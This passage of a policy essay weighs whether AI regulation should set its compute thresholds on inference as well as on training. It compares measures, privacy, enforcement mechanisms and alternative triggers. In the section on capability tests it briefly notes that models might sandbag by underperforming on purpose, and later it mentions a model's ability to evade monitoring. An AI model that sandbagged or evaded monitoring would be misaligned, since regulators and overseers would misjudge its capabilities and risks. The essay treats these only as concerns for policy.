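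Environmental regulators do something similar. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates thoroughly only if it does.

A filter like this can tolerate false alarms, because testing a harmless model wastes only some money. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and critics are right that training thresholds miss some capable ones. *Beyond Training* calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". A first filter can work even if training compute doesn't determine capability, but it needs dangerous models to be rare below the threshold and the regulator to have another way to catch the exceptions, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model.

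### Inference against the six properties

Heim and Koessler list six properties that make training compute a good filter. The table applies their list to two measures of inference compute: the most a provider allows per task and the total it uses to serve a model.

| Property | Training compute | Maximum per task | Total serving compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Roughly | Weakly, since some models can't use a high limit well | Mostly tracks popularity |
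| Easy to measure | Yes | Yes in tokens, harder in FLOP | Only where the provider runs the model |
| Hard to avoid | Yes | No, the provider can change a setting | Partly, if new versions restart the count |
| Available in advance | Yes, before training | Yes, but it can change any day | Only as a forecast |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes, through compute providers | Yes, by testing the service | Only with access to company logs |
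| Tracks the developer's resources | Yes | No | Yes, roughly |

A threshold that counts the maximum inference compute per task is the easiest to avoid. Under the combined formula with a weight of 0.7, the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters counts as 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP if its provider allows answers of up to 100,000 tokens. The provider could reduce that to 9 × 10^24 FLOP by lowering the limit to 1,000 tokens, then raise the limit again a month later. A developer would have to train a much worse model to cut its training compute by the same factor of 25.

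A supporter of the formula could reply that the rule has worked because the lower limit makes the service less capable. That is true for a customer who asks a question once, but not for one who repeats it many times or for a thief who copies the parameters.

The maximum also does not separate large companies from small ones. At AISI's prices, a billion-token job costs roughly $200, which almost anyone can afford, whereas a training run above the thresholds costs millions of dollars.

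Total serving compute does better here, since only a company with many customers or a lot of money can run up a large total.

Converting inference compute into training compute also requires an exchange rate, which depends on the performance test used. Regulators would therefore have to choose a test and decide at what stage to run it. Researchers don't agree on these choices, which is one reason Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use a related measure for now. That measure, effective compute, adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. Their other reason is that checking the figure may require access to trade secrets.

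### Reasons that have expired

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, which is less than current laws count, for three reasons. The research that links compute to performance measured pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and recalculating the total for every version would be a nuisance.

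The second reason no longer holds, since reinforcement learning can now reportedly take about as much compute as pre-training. So it would be risky to defend a training-only threshold because inference is small or awkward to measure today. A more durable reason is that reinforcement learning changes the parameters received by everyone who uses or steals the model, while customer use does not change them.

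Heim and Koessler also thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others that had far more pre-training compute. But OpenAI's o1 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index than GPT-4.5, even though o1 had a worse pre-training loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. Pre-training compute is therefore less closely correlated with ability than Heim and Koessler had reason to think in 2024. However, much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which existing laws can count without including customer use.

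### Inference happens after release

A regulator can't know how much inference customers will use until they have used it. That matters most for precautions during development. Heim and Koessler want companies to know before a training run starts that the law will cover the model, so that they can protect the parameters from theft during training.

The best reply is that a provider can declare a maximum before release, as Caparelli Piochi proposes for testing. EU law also has a precedent for a trigger that depends on use. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms once they reach 45 million average monthly users in the EU, although nobody knows at launch whether a platform will become that popular.

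That works when the harm grows with the number of users, but less well for a model that could help with a cyberattack in its first week on sale. A declared maximum solves the timing problem for closed models, although the regulator would have to decide what happens when the provider raises the limit. The Code of Practice handles this by requiring reassessment, but only for models already in the regulated category.

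### Inference belongs to a use

The same model can use 200 tokens to answer a cooking question or 200 million to look for a way into a company's network. A threshold that counted inference would therefore give one model different legal statuses on different services, or on the same service in different months.

Supporters of counting inference can fairly reply that much of the risk also comes from how models are used. Heim and Koessler agree about some risks, and want rules on bias in hiring or education, for example, to apply to the AI application regardless of how much compute its model took to train. A law could similarly put duties on companies that operate long-running agents. But that would be a separate rule, and it could use a more relevant trigger, such as whether an agent can run code on other people's computers.

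Courts could consider inference without any threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, suggests that training compute could help a court decide whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. Inference records could presumably do the same. A provider that let one customer use a billion tokens to probe a bank's network would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to investigate.

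### Watching customers

The privacy objection applies to some measures much more than others. A declared maximum reveals nothing about any customer. A total for the whole service needs only the token counts that providers already keep for billing. A threshold on the compute a task actually uses is more intrusive, because the provider has to work out which requests belong to the same task, possibly across several accounts.

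*Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, while monitoring a training run doesn't. Cloud companies can check the identity of the few customers who rent enough chips to train a large model. But inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many generated by software, and the customer behind them may be reselling the service. Caputo's warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* about governments abusing detailed records of AI use applies mainly to monitoring queries.

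The audited disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would partly protect customers' privacy, since the public would learn nothing about individual customers. But the auditor would see much more, including many transcripts, so customers would have to trust the auditor as well as the company.

The measures of inference compute that respect customers' privacy, a maximum or a total, are poor guides to dangerous use. Finding a customer who is planning an attack requires looking at what customers are doing. Providers already do some of this with software that checks for misuse, but they can scan requests for signs of an attack without adding up any customer's FLOP.

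### Heavy but harmless work

Suppose a hospital group uses the hypothetical model to summarise 10 million patient records at 5,000 tokens each, which takes 10^22 FLOP. An attack that uses 30 million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1,700 times less. Any threshold on a customer's total inference compute low enough to cover the attacker would also cover the hospital group, along with most research groups that use AI to search for new drugs or materials.

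A threshold on each task would suit the hospital better, since every summary is a small job. It would be harder on a mathematician who lets an agent work on one proof for a week, or on a small firm that has an agent rewrite its old accounting software.

Legislators could reduce the burden by placing the duties on large providers rather than on their customers. If crossing the threshold only required the provider to test the model at that budget, the hospital might never notice. This would work well for big AI companies, which can spread the cost of a test over millions of customers. It would work less well for companies that build agents on other people's models. Many of these companies are small and might prefer to cap their customers' jobs just below the threshold. The mathematician's agent would then stop in the middle of the proof, even though nobody had thought it was dangerous.

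### Gains in efficiency

A fixed amount of inference produces better results each year. A threshold of 20 million tokens would have covered o4-mini's FrontierMath run in April 2025 but missed GPT-5.2's run eight months later, which scored equally well with fewer tokens.

The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today would match one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP three years ago. So a changing relationship with capability isn't by itself a reason to count training compute and leave out inference.

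The speed of the change may differ, however. The FrontierMath comparison shows an 8.6-fold reduction in eight months, whereas a doubling every nine months gives less than a twofold reduction in that time. One pair of models on one test is weak evidence, and the newer model probably benefited from better training too. The nine-month figure is an older estimate, and algorithms have probably improved faster since.

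A combined formula would still be harder to keep current than a single threshold. The regulator would have to revise the training figure, the standard length of an answer and the exchange rate, and a new technique could change all three. Heim and Koessler see a dilemma even in revising one number. Better algorithms make smaller amounts of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let more small developers reach any given level of capability, so a lower threshold would burden many companies that can't easily bear it. Cheaper chips are a further reason to raise the threshold. By the estimate Heim and Koessler use, computation per dollar doubles about every two years, so the same training run costs about half as much now as in 2024.

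### Whether regulators could enforce it

Stored results, tool calls and other technical problems make inference hard to count, but some methods are available. Ansari's September 2026 survey, *Beyond Training*, covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference, grouped into those that monitor what happens, those that verify what a provider says, and those that enforce limits. One verification method relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

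Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years |
| Speculative | The mechanism exists only as an academic idea |

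The evidence came from academic papers and the documentation of four large providers. Where these disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. That is decent agreement for a small sample, though Ansari's agreement statistic ranges from 0.53 to 0.74 depending on how much weight a one-step disagreement gets.

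Fifteen of the twenty have a commercial basis today, which is the top rating, though that rating requires only that the underlying technology is in use. A billing system that counts tokens is a commercial basis for monitoring, but a regulator couldn't rely on its figures in court. The ratings also assume that the provider cooperates.

That presumption is a problem for a trigger, because a company near the threshold would have a reason to underreport its inference. It causes less trouble for duties on companies that the law already covers, since the regulator can demand records from them and penalise false ones. Ansari similarly sees training thresholds as a useful first screen and the inference mechanisms as tools for what happens afterwards.

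### Hooker's objection to all compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a broader criticism in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also argued that thresholds don't account for improvements at inference or for capability that emerges from how people use a model.

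Although the list of faults includes leaving inference out, its complaint about an unstable relationship applies to inference as well, perhaps with more force. The exchange rate between training and inference compute differs between tasks and between generations of models. Extra inference eventually stops helping and can coincide with worse results, as with Kimi-K2. A formula that adds inference to training compute combines two unstable relationships and also needs the exchange rate to stay constant.

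Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how limited a threshold's role should be. A filter can be useful even if it tracks risk only loosely, as long as the tests after it are good. This rebuts the claim that thresholds are useless, but not Hooker's concern that they soon become obsolete. If capable models below the threshold become common, a regulator who relies on the filter will test the wrong models. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute could eventually stop working as a proxy, but they expect this to happen gradually if it does.

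### A lower training threshold

Critics who want to leave inference out still have to account for models like R1. The simplest way is to allow for inference when setting the training-compute threshold. Heim and Koessler say regulators should base a threshold on what finished products can do, so a decision about GPT-4 would depend on how well ChatGPT performed. They also suggest a safety margin of about an order of magnitude for later improvements in how people get results from a model. On most language tasks, extra inference can replace about that much training compute.

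In 2024 they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and called a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 "a very cautious approach". The largest training runs have grown since then. If some models now take 10^27, as David Sacks says, the EU's unchanged threshold of 10^25 is now far below the largest models. Anthropic's federal proposal starts at the same level. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would remove much of that margin.

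Better algorithms have offset some of the margin, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is now more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2024. A lower threshold also covers many ordinary models, but the errors are at least predictable, since a developer can tell with one multiplication whether the law covers its model.

Heim and Koessler mention that a law could tie its threshold to the largest training run to date, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the number of covered models small without constant amendments. It would be a poor choice if the concern is inference, because every record-breaking run would raise the threshold and exempt smaller models just as cheaper inference made them more useful.

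### Capability as the trigger

If compute is only a proxy for capability, a law could use test results instead. Tests can account for inference directly, and they would identify a small model that reasons well as easily as a large one.

Heim and Koessler judge capability tests by the same six properties and find them better than training compute on risk but worse on nearly everything else. Good tests are expensive. Proving that a model lacks an ability is hard because a different prompt may bring it out. Nobody can run the tests before the model exists, and forecasts of the results are unreliable. An outside checker needs expertise and access to the model. Developers could also choose favourable tests or train a model to score badly, and some models might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

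Relying on test results would also be circular, because the law would have to specify which models need testing before anyone knew the results. Testing every model at high inference budgets would be wasteful. Short benchmarks could screen models first, but they are the most likely to miss an ability that appears only after millions of tokens. That is a good reason to keep compute as the first filter.

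Since November 2026, discussion has concentrated on limits based on pre-training loss, which Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan's concerns are that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, that a company could easily worsen its figure without weakening the model, and that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people didn't intend. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate gaming with the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite loss. They still support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because auditors would probably notice egregious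 cheating. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Before pre-training, a developer could only forecast loss, which would be a further weakness in a legal trigger. A loss trigger would also leave open whether to count inference.

### Regulating companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead propose attaching duties to the companies that develop the most advanced AI, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. A company that met the trigger would have to manage the risks of everything it builds, however it divides its compute between training and inference.

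Spending does well on most of Heim and Koessler's properties. Companies plan it in advance, accountants can audit it, and a company can't cut it much without doing less research. A trigger based on company spending would spare small developers by design. It would also cover models that never go on sale, and all of Anthropic's 2026 models, whether they took more or less than 10^26 FLOP. Nobody would need an exchange rate or a definition of a task, and customers' records would stay private.

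However, a company's research spending is only weakly linked to any particular model. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research may release a tiny model for translating menus as well as one that can find security flaws, and the law shouldn't demand the same tests of both. Some duties suit the company as a whole, such as publishing a safety framework, protecting its computers and reporting incidents. But to decide which tests each model needs, the company or the regulator still has to sort the models, and training compute remains the easiest way to start. California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test.

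A spending trigger also misses efficient developers and people who use other companies' open-weight models. A criminal group that spends $100,000 running a downloaded model does no AI research, and the developer of that model may be too small for the law to cover. A threshold that counted inference would legally cover such a group, but it would work in practice only if the group reported its own use.
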